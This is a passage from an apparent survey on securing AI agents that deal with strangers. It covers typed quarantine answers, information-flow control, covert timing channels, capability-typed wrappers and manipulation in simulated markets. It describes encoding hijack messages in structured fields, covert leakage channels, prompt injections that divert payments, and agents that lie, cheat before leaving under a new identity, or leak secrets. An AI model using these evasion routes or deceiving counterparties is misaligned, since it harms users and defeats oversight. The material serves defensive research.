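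An attacker who has completely taken over the quarantined model can only choose which of the $N$ answers it gives. With everything else fixed, the privileged model can respond in at most $N$ different ways. For a single slot, Ana could test her agent on all 63 possible answers in advance. She couldn't test every possible set of slots, because there are about $9 \times 10^{18}$. An ordinary email can carry about a hundred times as many bits as a set of slots, in sentences that the model can interpret.

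Long lists weaken the guarantee because they can carry text in code. A list of 11 slots can carry more than 63 bits because, unlike a set, it records order and repetition, and a list with no maximum length can carry any amount. Sixty-three slots are also enough to stand for the capital letters, the small letters, the ten digits and a space, so a hijacked quarantined model could in principle spell out a message as a series of meeting times. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent such "decoding attacks". The privileged model would still have to recognize the code and obey the message, which may be unlikely. But without a limit, Ana's safety would again depend on how a language model reacts to hostile input, which the design was supposed to avoid.

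Decimals have a similar problem. A computer usually stores one in 64 bits, enough for eight characters of text, so a form with ten decimal fields could hold a short sentence. An integer of unlimited size can hold any text, since every text file on a computer is already stored as one long number. Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer can't contain a command because a command needs some free text, which is convincing for a score from 0 to 10 but wrong for an integer with no size limit. A careful designer would give every number a range and round it. A price between 0 and 100 dollars, in whole cents, carries only about 13 bits.

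The bug-fixing handoff can carry the most bits of the three. Suppose a program has 2,048 files of up to 1,024 lines. The file number carries 11 bits, the role 3, and the two line numbers up to 10 each, so each place carries up to 34 bits. Two places carry more than any set of weekly slots. Yet the bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successes, while the calendar agent lost none. The bit count measures how many messages an attacker can choose between, but it is a poor guide to whether an honest sender can express what matters.

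### Choosing the questions during the task

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable handoff can be hard to design. The one for bug fixing took them considerable testing, and every new kind of task needs its own handoff. A form for Ana and Ben might include a field for the meeting place, with "office", "station" and "online" as choices. Ben could then say that Monday works if they meet at the station, but he couldn't use the form to suggest a walk in the park.

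*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the acting model chooses the type of each answer as it works. The system replaces the parts of a web page that strangers can write, such as reviews and comments, with labelled placeholders. To learn what a placeholder hides, the acting model writes a question and specifies whether the answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from a list. A quarantined model reads the hidden text and answers. The acting model can safely write the question because it hasn't read anything written by a stranger.

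On ten websites built for the test, agents completed about as many tasks with the defence as without it, and in a separate test none of the attacks succeeded. The guarantee depends on an honest site owner and correct labels on every untrusted part of the page. Three real sites each needed 15 to 30 labelling rules.

Small answers add up when a model can keep asking. Twenty yes-or-no questions carry 20 bits, enough to select one of about a million possibilities. *Trident* therefore gives each task a budget. An ordinary program charges one bit for a yes or no, $\log_2 k$ bits for a choice among $k$ categories, and more if the length of a list can vary. It also charges a separate feedback budget when the acting model learns whether a query or action succeeded, because an attacker may be able to cause the failure. With an influence budget of $\beta$ bits and a feedback budget of $\sigma$ bits,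 an attacker can choose among at most

$$2^{\beta + \sigma}$$

different runs of the agent, where a run is the series of actions the agent proposes and the replies it gets.

The proof multiplies the number of possible values for each answer, so the bits add up. An answer with three possible values followed by one with four allows 12 sequences, and $\log_2 3 + \log_2 4 = \log_2 12$. If the user's request, the model's random choices and any approvals by the user stay the same, the sequence of answers determines everything the acting model does, so there can't be more runs than sequences. The researchers checked the proof in Lean.

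They tested the system on 45 tasks in which the agent has to read a stranger's text to know what to do, such as dealing with a caterer's requests. A typical task used 19 to 26 bits of influence, which allows between half a million and 67 million different runs, far too many for anyone to inspect them all. They also set the budgets too high to stop anything in these tests. They credit the low rate of successful attacks to hiding the untrusted text, rules on which actions are allowed, and a user who approves unusual actions.

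With four different models, the system completed 54% to 74% of the tasks under attack. With GPT-4.1, the defended agent completed 54% and an undefended agent completed 20%. Without an attack, the undefended agent outperformed the defended one by about 25 percentage points. The researchers examined 48 failures and found only one in which the acting model needed text it wasn't allowed to see. In most of the others, one of the models made a mistake, such as choosing the wrong record. Typed answers may therefore reduce performance less than the bug-fixing result suggests when the acting model can ask follow-up questions, although a task such as paying a caterer also requires less explanation than repairing a program.

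If the user granted every request for approval, 3% to 5% of attacks on these tasks succeeded, and none did if the user refused every request that showed the attacker's action. The rate for real users will fall between the two. Willison expected people to habitually click "OK" as fast as possible, and this system asked for approval about once per attacked task. In the test with a coordinator and expert agents, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 36.7% to 1.1% even when the user granted every request.

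All these designs cost more to run because they use at least two models where an undefended agent uses one. Nikolić and colleagues measured typical costs of 1.05 to 1.84 times those of an undefended agent. The system in *Trident*, which uses a third model to write the rules for each task, cost about ten cents per task with GPT-4.1, compared with about one cent for an undefended agent. Ten cents is little to spend on paying an invoice, but it adds up when an agent sorts thousands of emails.

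Jacob and colleagues also state that their method does not prevent deception. A hijacked quarantined model can return false answers in the correct format, and so can an uncompromised one misled by a dishonest email. Restricting answers to a few bits limits the number of possible false answers, but not the damage each can do. If Ana's agent pays whenever the answer to "Is this invoice genuine?" is yes, one false bit is enough to make it pay a fake invoice.

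## Controlling where information can flow

Typed answers limit what Ben's emails can do to Ana's agent, but they don't limit what the agent tells Ben. Permissions don't either, since an agent that may read Ana's calendar and write to Ben can send him the calendar's contents. Information-flow control adds rules on where data, and anything a program computes from it, may go.

### Noninterference

The strictest rule of this kind is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined for any system that takes commands and shows results. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does can change what the second group sees. To test this, take any history $w$, which lists commands in order with the user who gave each one. Let $\text{view}_u(w)$ be what user $u$ sees at the end, and let $w_{-G}$ be the same history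 without the commands from group $G$. The group doesn't interfere with $u$ if, for every possible history,

$$\text{view}_u(w) = \text{view}_u(w_{-G})$$

The definition applies to sets of commands as it does to groups of users. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, the commands create, change or delete a file that doesn't exist at the start. If these commands don't interfere with a particular user, the system must always report to that user that the file doesn't exist, even after somebody has created it. A reply of "access denied" would break the rule if it appeared only when the file existed.

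Suppose Ana enters an appointment for Thursday at ten, and Ben's agent then proposes that hour. Ana's agent declines, but it would have accepted without her entry in the history. Ben sees different replies in the two cases, so Ana interferes with Ben. The refusal reveals that the hour is busy, even though it gives no reason. If her agent stayed silent only about sensitive hours, Ben would learn which hours are sensitive. To satisfy the rule, it would have to give the same replies whatever the calendar contained, so there would be no point in connecting it to the calendar.

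### Releasing something on purpose

Many ordinary programs have the same difficulty. In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers give password checking and the purchase of information as examples of programs that seem secure but break noninterference. When a cash machine rejects a wrong four-digit PIN, a thief learns that the PIN is one of the other 9,999. A seller's file must stay secret until the buyer pays, then become readable.

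Researchers call a deliberate release of this kind declassification. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands write that a principal worry is that an attacker will use the release mechanism to extract more than the designer intended. For example, Ana intends to reveal one hour when she can meet. Ben's agent can get her whole timetable by proposing every hour, even though she would have permitted each answer by itself. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly excluded from their approach what people infer by combining facts they are allowed to know.

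A release rule therefore has to limit the total information released as well as the type of answer. If Ana's agent considered at most five proposals for each meeting, its yes-or-no replies would reveal at most five bits. If each proposed hour independently had a 50% chance of being free, all five proposals would fail about 3% of the time. Ana may accept that failure rate in exchange for the limit on disclosure, but a proof can't establish whether she should. Goguen and Meseguer divided securing a system into four steps: finding out what its users need, stating those needs as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. They considered only the proof purely mathematical.

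### Confinement and covert channels

A release rule covers the replies that Ana knows her agent is sending. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) covers other ways data can escape. In the paper, a customer gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote, and wants to be sure that the program's owner can't get the data from it. Lampson called this the confinement problem. A program that gives wrong results at least leaves the customer with evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

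Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to the owner's files, or send a message. Others are harder to spot:

- The owner must receive a copy of the bill, so the program can encode data in the amount.
- Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The confined program can open and close a file that it may only read, while the owner's program keeps testing whether the file is in use.
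- The program can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk. Another program on the same machine can detect the pattern from changes in its own speed.

Lampson introduced the term *covert channel* for a route like the last one, which was not intended to carry information. Other activity on the machine makes such a channel noisy and slow, but a suitable code can still get the message through as long as the program has any effect on the machine's speed.

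Timing is the simplest case. Suppose a stranger wrote the part of Ana's agent that answers Ben, and it may send only "free" or "busy". For a busy hour, it replies after one second if the reason is medical and after three seconds if it isn't. The two messages are identical, but if Ben knows what the delays mean, he learns one bit about Ana's health. At one bit per message, 128 messages are enough to leak a typical encryption key. Software can also leak this way by accident, for instance if an agent takes longer to search a crowded day than an empty one.

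Complete isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson judged it impractical because a confined program couldn't call any other program, including the operating system. The alternative was to let the customer determine what goes into each channel. For the bill, the customer calculates the price from published rates, as on a purchase order, and the program's owner can refuse the job. For timing, the operating system has to make the program keep to a schedule. If Ana's system sent every reply exactly ten seconds after the question, Ben could learn nothing from the delay, as long as the answer was always ready by then. But every reply would take as long as the slowest. Lampson's less demanding suggestion was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

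All of this assumes the designer knows where the channels are. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. His doubt has held up well, and even seL4's proof about timing was still unfinished in June 2026.

### Secrets in a typed wrapper

Covert channels are usually slow, whereas an agent that can print or email a secret can leak all of it at once. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming language to block these ordinary routes. In its system, TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities in Types), the agent writes short Scala 3 programs instead of calling tools directly, and the compiler checks each program before it runs.

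In this system, a capability is an ordinary value in the program, such as access to a file or the network. The type of each function lists the capabilities the function can use. A function of type `String -> String` turns one piece of text into another and can't use any capabilities. A function of type `String ->{f} Unit` takes a piece of text, returns nothing useful, and can use the file `f`. In Scala, a function whose type lists no capabilities is called *pure*, and it can't write to a file, send a message or print anything.

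Odersky and colleagues assume that the language model behind the agent may be an attacker, since it runs on another company's computers. Secrets must therefore never reach the model, even when its task involves them. When a program reads a file from a protected folder, it gets the contents in a wrapper called `Classified`. The program can work on them only by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions and puts the result in another wrapper.

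The documentation that agents receive includes a program that the compiler accepts:

1. `val secret = readClassified("/data/secrets/key.txt")` reads a key from a protected file. The variable `secret` holds the wrapper.
2. `val processed = secret.map(_.trim.toUpperCase)` removes any spaces around the key and puts it in capitals. The function uses no capabilities, so the compiler allows it.
3. `println(processed)` prints the result. The agent sees only `Classified(****)`, while a separate channel shows the real text on the user's own screen.

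In one test, an agent tried to print a key from inside the wrapper:

`githubKey.map { key => println(s"GitHub API Key: $key") }`

Printing requires an output capability, so the compiler lists that capability in this function's type. `map` accepts only functions whose capability list is empty, so the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs. It rejected another program for the same reason when an agent tried to write secret text to a file. It would also reject a function that just printed "hello", because it checks only which capabilities a function can use, not what the function would do with them. This rules out some harmless programs, but it makes the check quick and independent of the model's intentions.

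A program could also try to leak information about the key by crashing only when the key begins with a certain letter. TACIT turns such errors into ordinary values that can stay inside the wrapper. If a task requires reading the secret, such as summarizing a confidential report, the program can pass the wrapped text to another language model that the user trusts and runs locally. The summary comes back wrapped too. TACIT reverses Willison's pattern by treating the model that acts, rather than the model that reads, as untrusted.

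As Odersky and colleagues point out, a sandbox that lets an agent both read private files and contact its model provider can't stop data in those files from reaching the provider.

### How TACIT performed

Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper on a software project with a folder of keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials, and added 11 malicious requests. Some of these were open requests for the secrets, and others were written as if they came from somebody with authority, such as a system administrator in an emergency. They ran all 131 trials on two models, with and without the wrapper.

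| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with wrapper | Claude Sonnet 4.6, without | MiniMax M2.5, with wrapper | MiniMax M2.5, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 131 trials: no secret leaked | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 91.6% |
| 120 trials with an injection: no secret leaked | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| 11 malicious requests: no secret leaked | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 27.3% |
| 120 trials with an injection: task completed | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

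The perfect scores are expected from the design. The overall figures understate the difference because most trials used injections that the models usually resisted anyway. Without the wrapper, MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 malicious trials.

Surprisingly, the agents completed more tasks with the protection than without it. Odersky and colleagues think Claude's large gain may be an artifact of their setup. Without the wrapper, Claude often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

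The researchers also measured how having to write checked programs affects agents' performance, using public benchmarks that don't involve secrets. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models each did slightly better with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the clearer data format and the compiler's error messages. At most 8% of the programs in these tests needed a second attempt, and compiling usually took less than a second. On a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five bugs.

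The results were less favourable on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted attacks that Suresh and Gao also used. TACIT stopped all but one of 1,926 attacks across two models, but the agents completed only 40% to 69% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of work. In the attack that TACIT didn't stop, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker had recommended another. Odersky and colleagues compare TACIT with CaMeL, which they describe as tracking labels on data at run time in a restricted form of Python. With one of the models, CaMeL completed more tasks than TACIT in all four types of work, including 81.4% against 52.9% for office work.

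The same group (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026, in *LACUNA*) has since built a system in which the model's programs can call the model again for parts of a task. The system checks each program as a whole, so a rejected program can't leave a job half done. In one example, a program would subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and then return the wrong type of result. The compiler rejects it before the subtraction happens, so the balance stays at 100. The system solved 76.0% of 392 customer-service tasks, about as many as an ordinary agent.

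### What the types don't cover

TACIT controls what an agent's program can do with a secret, but it doesn't ensure that the program's answer is correct. For example, an agent can summarize the wrong contract without breaking any rule.

It doesn't cover timing either. A function inside the wrapper can run for longer when the first bit of a key is 1, and the agent can learn that bit by measuring the delay. The compiler also has no control over what outside commands do when the agent starts them, such as a tool for comparing versions of a file. Odersky and colleagues recommend a short list of permitted commands, with a sandbox around them where security is critical. There are machine-checked proofs for the underlying type system, but the researchers have yet to prove that the restricted form of Scala that agents must use is as secure as intended.

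Ana's main obstacle is releasing information deliberately. If her calendar were in a wrapper, her agent could write a program that works out whether Thursday at ten is free, but the answer would be in a wrapper too, so the agent couldn't send it to Ben. Because the agent lacks the capability that opens wrappers, somebody would have to write a trusted function that releases this one answer. Odersky and colleagues suggest putting release rules, and limits on how often a program may use them, in TACIT's library, but leave both to future work.

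### Labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES system, which lets the agent call tools in the usual way and checks each call as it happens. FIDES labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result counts as trusted only if both sources are trusted.

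Before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the labels with a policy. For example, the policy might allow a payment only if no untrusted data influenced the decision, and allow an email only if every recipient is permitted to read everything that went into it.

Language models complicate this, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a conversation influenced a model's output. Odersky and colleagues object that labels on data get lost once the data enters a conversation. FIDES deals with this by labelling the whole conversation. After the model reads one untrusted email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, and the policy may block most of what it tries to do. To avoid this, FIDES uses variable names and a quarantined model, as in Willison's pattern, but it hides data only when reading it would make the conversation's label more restrictive.

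Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks had succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks. With the checks, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The difference was in how many tasks the agents could still complete when no attack was under way:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
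|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent on average, and about 16 more when both used o1, a stronger model. Some of the remaining failures were by design, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids for untrusted text.

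No attacks succeeded, but that result depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. Developers of real systems don't have a list of those places. The researchers also tested only one style of attack, although the checks don't depend on how an attacker words the text.

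FIDES guarantees less than noninterference. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out forbidden direct flows of data but allows an observer to learn something from which actions the agent takes. They rejected noninterference as too restrictive, because under it, an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects. Even a check that works as intended can reveal information. If the policy blocks a reply because the agent has read a private entry, Ben may guess from the silence that there was one. The guarantee also does not cover timing, and neither does TACIT's.

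Ana would need an exception to the rules here too. Suppose only Ana and her doctor may read a calendar entry, and only Ana and Ben may read Ben's email. A reply that depends on both may then go only to Ana, so FIDES would block even the word "busy" to Ben. But its labels can also record the type of an answer, and a policy could use this to let a yes or no through because it carries at most one bit. The type doesn't record how many answers the agent has already sent, so to enforce a limit of five proposals, the policy would also have to check the agent's earlier actions. Costa and colleagues describe this extension as straightforward.

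## Being misled by messages that obey the rules

Labels and types control where a message can go and what form it takes, but they don't ensure that it is true. A dishonest review could still get 10 out of 10 from the shopping agent of Jacob and colleagues, and a parser would accept that score because its form is valid.

Taking the median of many scores, as that agent did, gives only limited protection against false ones. For example, a seller could add false ratings of 10 to a kettle that nine honest buyers had rated 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

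| False ratings added | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 5 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 10 |

As long as honest ratings outnumber false ones, the false ones can move the median a long way, but not outside the range of the honest ratings. Once false ratings are the majority, the seller controls the median completely, and the mean becomes the better guide. So the median protects buyers only if false ratings are expensive enough to stay in the minority. The median also doesn't help when honest buyers all make the same mistake, such as rating the kettle before its heating element fails.

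### The judge and the prosecutor

A message can change its receiver's behavior in the sender's favor without leaving the receiver worse off. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an exact example. A judge wants to reach the right verdict, and a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the inquiry and draws the correct conclusion from its result.

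Without any evidence, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely to be innocent. An inquiry that always revealed the truth would convict 30%. The prosecutor's best inquiry has two possible results, "guilty" and "innocent". It reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for three sevenths of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, that gives:

| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
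|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

If the judge hears "innocent", she knows the defendant is innocent and acquits. If she hears "guilty", the chance of guilt is 30 in 60, so both verdicts are equally good, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. She convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty. The result hardly depends on how she breaks the tie. If the inquiry reported "guilty" for 29 innocent defendants instead of 30, she would strictly prefer to convict, and the prosecutor would get 59 convictions.

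The prosecutor can't shift the judge's beliefs upwards on average. Her belief in guilt is 0 for 40% of defendants and 0.5 for the other 60%, and the average equals the 30% she started with:

$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$$

Correct reasoning imposes no other limit. The prosecutor gains by making the judge certain of innocence when she acquits and only just sure enough of guilt when she convicts.

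With the inquiry, the judge is right 70 times in 100, since she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right about the 70 who are innocent. The prosecutor has therefore changed 60 verdicts without making her less accurate, but the 30 innocent people she convicts are worse off. She would be much more accurate if the inquiry revealed everything.

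Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that if the judge understands the situation, the prosecutor could not do better with any other form of communication, even one that allowed lying. Choosing which facts come to light is therefore at least as effective as lying to somebody who expects lies. A seller's agent can influence a buyer in a similar way by choosing which tests to run on a used laptop. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) includes the example of a school that may improve its students' job prospects by issuing only coarse grades, even though employers know the grading policy.

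### When free information can do harm

The judge was safe because of a general result, which Game Theory 101, a teaching website, credits to the statistician David Blackwell. Free information can't lower the expected payoff of a rational agent that decides alone. Let $u(a, \omega)$ be the payoff from action $a$ when the truth is $\omega$, and let $s$ be the message. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\omega) \mid s]\right] \;\geq\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\omega)]$$

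The right side is the best the agent can do with one action chosen in advance. The left side is the best it can do by choosing after it hears the message. It could still take the same action every time and get the value on the right side, so being able to choose can't leave it worse off on average. A single message can still mislead it, as happens whenever the judge convicts an innocent person.

The result requires the agent to know how reliable the message is. Suppose the judge believes that the inquiry always reveals the truth, but the prosecutor has arranged for it to report "guilty" every time. She convicts all 100 defendants and is right about only 30, far fewer than if she had heard nothing. Kamenica's review likewise assumes that receivers understand how the sender generates the information, but agents dealing with strangers often don't. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome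 to the Age of Agent Ads*, found that false information planted on the web, even without any instruction to the model, could change how some leading models ranked products, jobs and rentals.

The agent must also be able to ignore what doesn't help, but real agents have limited attention. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of search results an agent received in a simulated market from three to a hundred. The customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that their market design caused part of the drop, but a perfectly rational agent would have looked at the best three results and ignored the rest.

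The result can also fail when other agents know what an agent has learned. Suppose Ana is selling a used car that is equally likely to be good or worthless. A good one is worth 80 to her and 100 to Ben, and a worthless one is worth nothing to either. If neither knows which it is, the car is worth 40 to Ana and 50 to Ben on average, so they can trade at 45 and each expects to gain 5.

Now a mechanic offers Ana a free inspection, and Ben will know that she has had it. After the inspection, Ana won't sell a good car for less than 80. Ben won't pay 80, because she would also sell him a worthless car at that price, so the car is still worth only 50 to him on average. No sale at a positive price is possible, and each of them loses the expected gain of 5. Ana would have done better to refuse the inspection publicly. She might have profited if she could have inspected the car in secret.

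Threats work in a similar way, since there is little point in threatening someone who is known not to receive messages. But strategic settings don't always punish knowledge. Bassan, Gossner and Scarsini (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, describe a general class of games in which more information benefits every player. Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, shows that relaxing the assumption of common knowledge can restore the original result. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

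### Lies in simulated markets

Bansal and colleagues built their market at Microsoft to study agents on both sides of a sale. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It searches a catalogue, questions the businesses' agents, receives offers and pays for one. The customer gains the value of the order minus its price, but an order that lacks a required dish or amenity is worth nothing. The largest markets had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses.

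To test manipulation, the researchers gave one business a dishonest description. Some versions listed fake awards, some included invented reviews and claims of many satisfied customers, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Two others contained prompt injections, one mild and one framed as an emergency.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly resistant, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. When the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B, the injections often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Fake awards and invented popularity also worked on the last two, which are small open models. Better models clearly help, but no restaurant in the test has a real award. A model that ignores all awards would therefore look just as resistant as one that can tell real awards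 from fake ones, even though it would serve its customers worse.

All the models accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. A dishonest seller can therefore often win a sale by answering first, even without a convincing lie.

More recent work studies agents that lie. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents buy and sell, and compared sellers' claims with records of what they owned and its condition. The researchers took control of 20 agents in each market and ran them on one of five models. They told these agents to describe goods truthfully and list only what they owned. In some runs, they also told them to exploit other traders.

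With the ordinary instructions, 15.4% of these sellers' agreed deals went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than described. With the added instruction, the figure rose to 33.4%. The increase varied greatly between models. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, but GPT-5.5's rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%.

Some of the trouble arose without bad intent. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise one item to several buyers. Sales targets and deadlines raised the number of such attempts from 71 to 107. A buyer can't tell that such a promise is false without seeing the seller's other conversations. The simulated platform deliberately didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so a real platform could prevent much of this by reserving it.

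### Misleading with the truth

Shops can steer an agent without saying anything false about their products. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) built nine online marketplaces, each in two versions with the same products, prices and facts. One version was neutral. The other used eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings, countdowns, preselected extras and costs that appear only late in the purchase. Each task had one best product. Across five model families, agents bought it 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the version with sales techniques.

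This measure is strict because an agent that buys the second-best laptop counts as a failure. The drop is still remarkably large, since the products had not changed. Position alone had a large effect. When the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top, the number of agents that looked at it rose from 45 to all 60, while the number that bought it rose from none to 48.

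Newer models and longer reasoning helped. In the general shop with all eight techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90.0% with a lot. But in a catalogue of 2,112 products, the same model at the same high reasoning level succeeded 90% of the time in the neutral version and in none of 50 attempts with the techniques. Every time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought something acceptable. When Li and colleagues had the agent write down the user's aims before browsing and verify its decision before buying, its success rate rose to 80%. That suggests the model could do the task but didn't look far enough without a procedure to follow.

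An agent can also lose money for its owner in an honest negotiation. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In one market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, which the employees then carried out. In parallel markets, some people were represented by the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and others by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus.

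The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't notice that they were getting worse deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. These were colleagues trading small items, and nobody had told the agents to cheat. But the result shows a weakness in any defence that relies on complaints, since people won't report losses they haven't noticed.

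### Reputation and deposits

Online markets mostly rely on reputation. Buyers rate sellers, and a seller who cheats loses future customers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o agents. In the test, only the seller knows whether a product is high or low quality. An honest sale of a high-quality product earns the seller $4. Selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one earns the seller $6 and costs the buyer $4.

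When the researchers questioned sellers' agents before they acted, every seller showed an intention to cheat towards the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt. In about 63% of cases they also showed an intention to return under a new identity. The questions may have suggested some of these ideas, but human sellers do the same. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. Reputation protects least against a stranger who needs to cheat only once, and software agents can probably change identity more easily than people can. Sellers can also buy fake reviews, which affect the median as shown earlier.

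A deposit can deter a seller who has no future to protect. Lei and colleagues let sellers back a claim of high quality with $8. A buyer who suspects a lie pays $1 to challenge it, and wins the $8 if the claim was false. If buyers challenge false claims with probability $p$, a cheat expects to earn

$$6 - 8p$$

which is less than the honest $4 once $p$ is above one quarter. Buyers therefore don't need to check everything.

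With deposits, the average number of deceptive sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, buyers' total gain nearly doubled, and sellers' profits rose by about a third. Deposits made little difference when the researchers told sellers that they were in a price war, with 8.0 deceptive sales against 9.8 under reputation alone. Sellers in that test could talk to one another, and deception was already much lower in all of its reputation-only markets, so the benefit of deposits depends heavily on the setting. Each setting had only five runs, all with one older model.

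A more basic limit is that deposits, like escrow, work only if somebody can establish the truth afterwards. That is possible for a broken camera, but much harder for Ben's statement that he is free only on Friday at five, or for a seller's claim that another buyer is interested.

### Independent sources and verifiable claims

Ana's agent can instead ask several sources. If each of three sources is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong only 2.8% of the time:

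$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If all three copied the same article, the risk is still 10%. An agent often can't tell these cases apart. Anyone can publish the same false story on several websites, and tracing where each site got it takes time. Two agents that run on the same language model may also fall for the same trick, so asking both can add very little to asking one.

An agent is safer relying on claims it can check for itself. In the markets that Wang and colleagues ran for 30 simulated days, traders received 282 unsupported claims about reputation from other agents, and according to the records, no trader acted on any of them. This may be because agents could look up one another's profiles.

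Inspection of goods had a similar effect on the profits of cheating. The instruction to exploit others raised sellers' average weekly earnings from $20 to $33. Wang and colleagues then recalculated earnings, assuming that every buyer who inspected an item would notice any problem and refuse it. The increase almost vanished, with earnings of $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under the exploitative ones. That assumption is optimistic, and buyers could inspect goods only when they met the seller. Under the exploitative instruction, all 14 bad deals that remained after the recalculation involved shipped goods.

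Even a claim that anyone can verify may be only part of the truth. A seller can show a genuine certificate for the laptop's battery but leave out the screen test. A buyer who knows that the seller has the screen test can take its omission as a sign of a bad result, which gives sellers with good results a reason to show them. This doesn't work if the buyer doesn't know the test exists, or if honest sellers often lack one. Ana's agent could protect itself by asking every seller for the same list of tests, as long as somebody had worked out which tests to include.

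Ben's calendar provider could sign a statement that Friday at five is his only free hour. The signature would prove what the calendar contained, but Ben could have filled it with invented appointments that morning. If the statement is true, Ana also learns that he is busy every other hour of the week, which is more than he needed to reveal to arrange one meeting.

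## Does useful interaction force exploitable openness?

Every defence described so far leaves Ben some way to affect Ana, if only by choosing among the hours her agent will accept or by lying about Friday. A pessimist can turn this pattern into a general argument:

1. An agent gains from a message only if the message can change what the agent does.
2. Whatever can change what an agent does gives the sender some control over it.
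3. The receiver can't in general tell harmful messages from helpful ones.
4. So richer interaction brings exposure that grows without limit.

If the argument is sound, engineers can only delay exploitation, and a careful agent should interact with others as little as it can. The premises are mostly right, but they don't support a conclusion this strong.

### A message has to be able to change something

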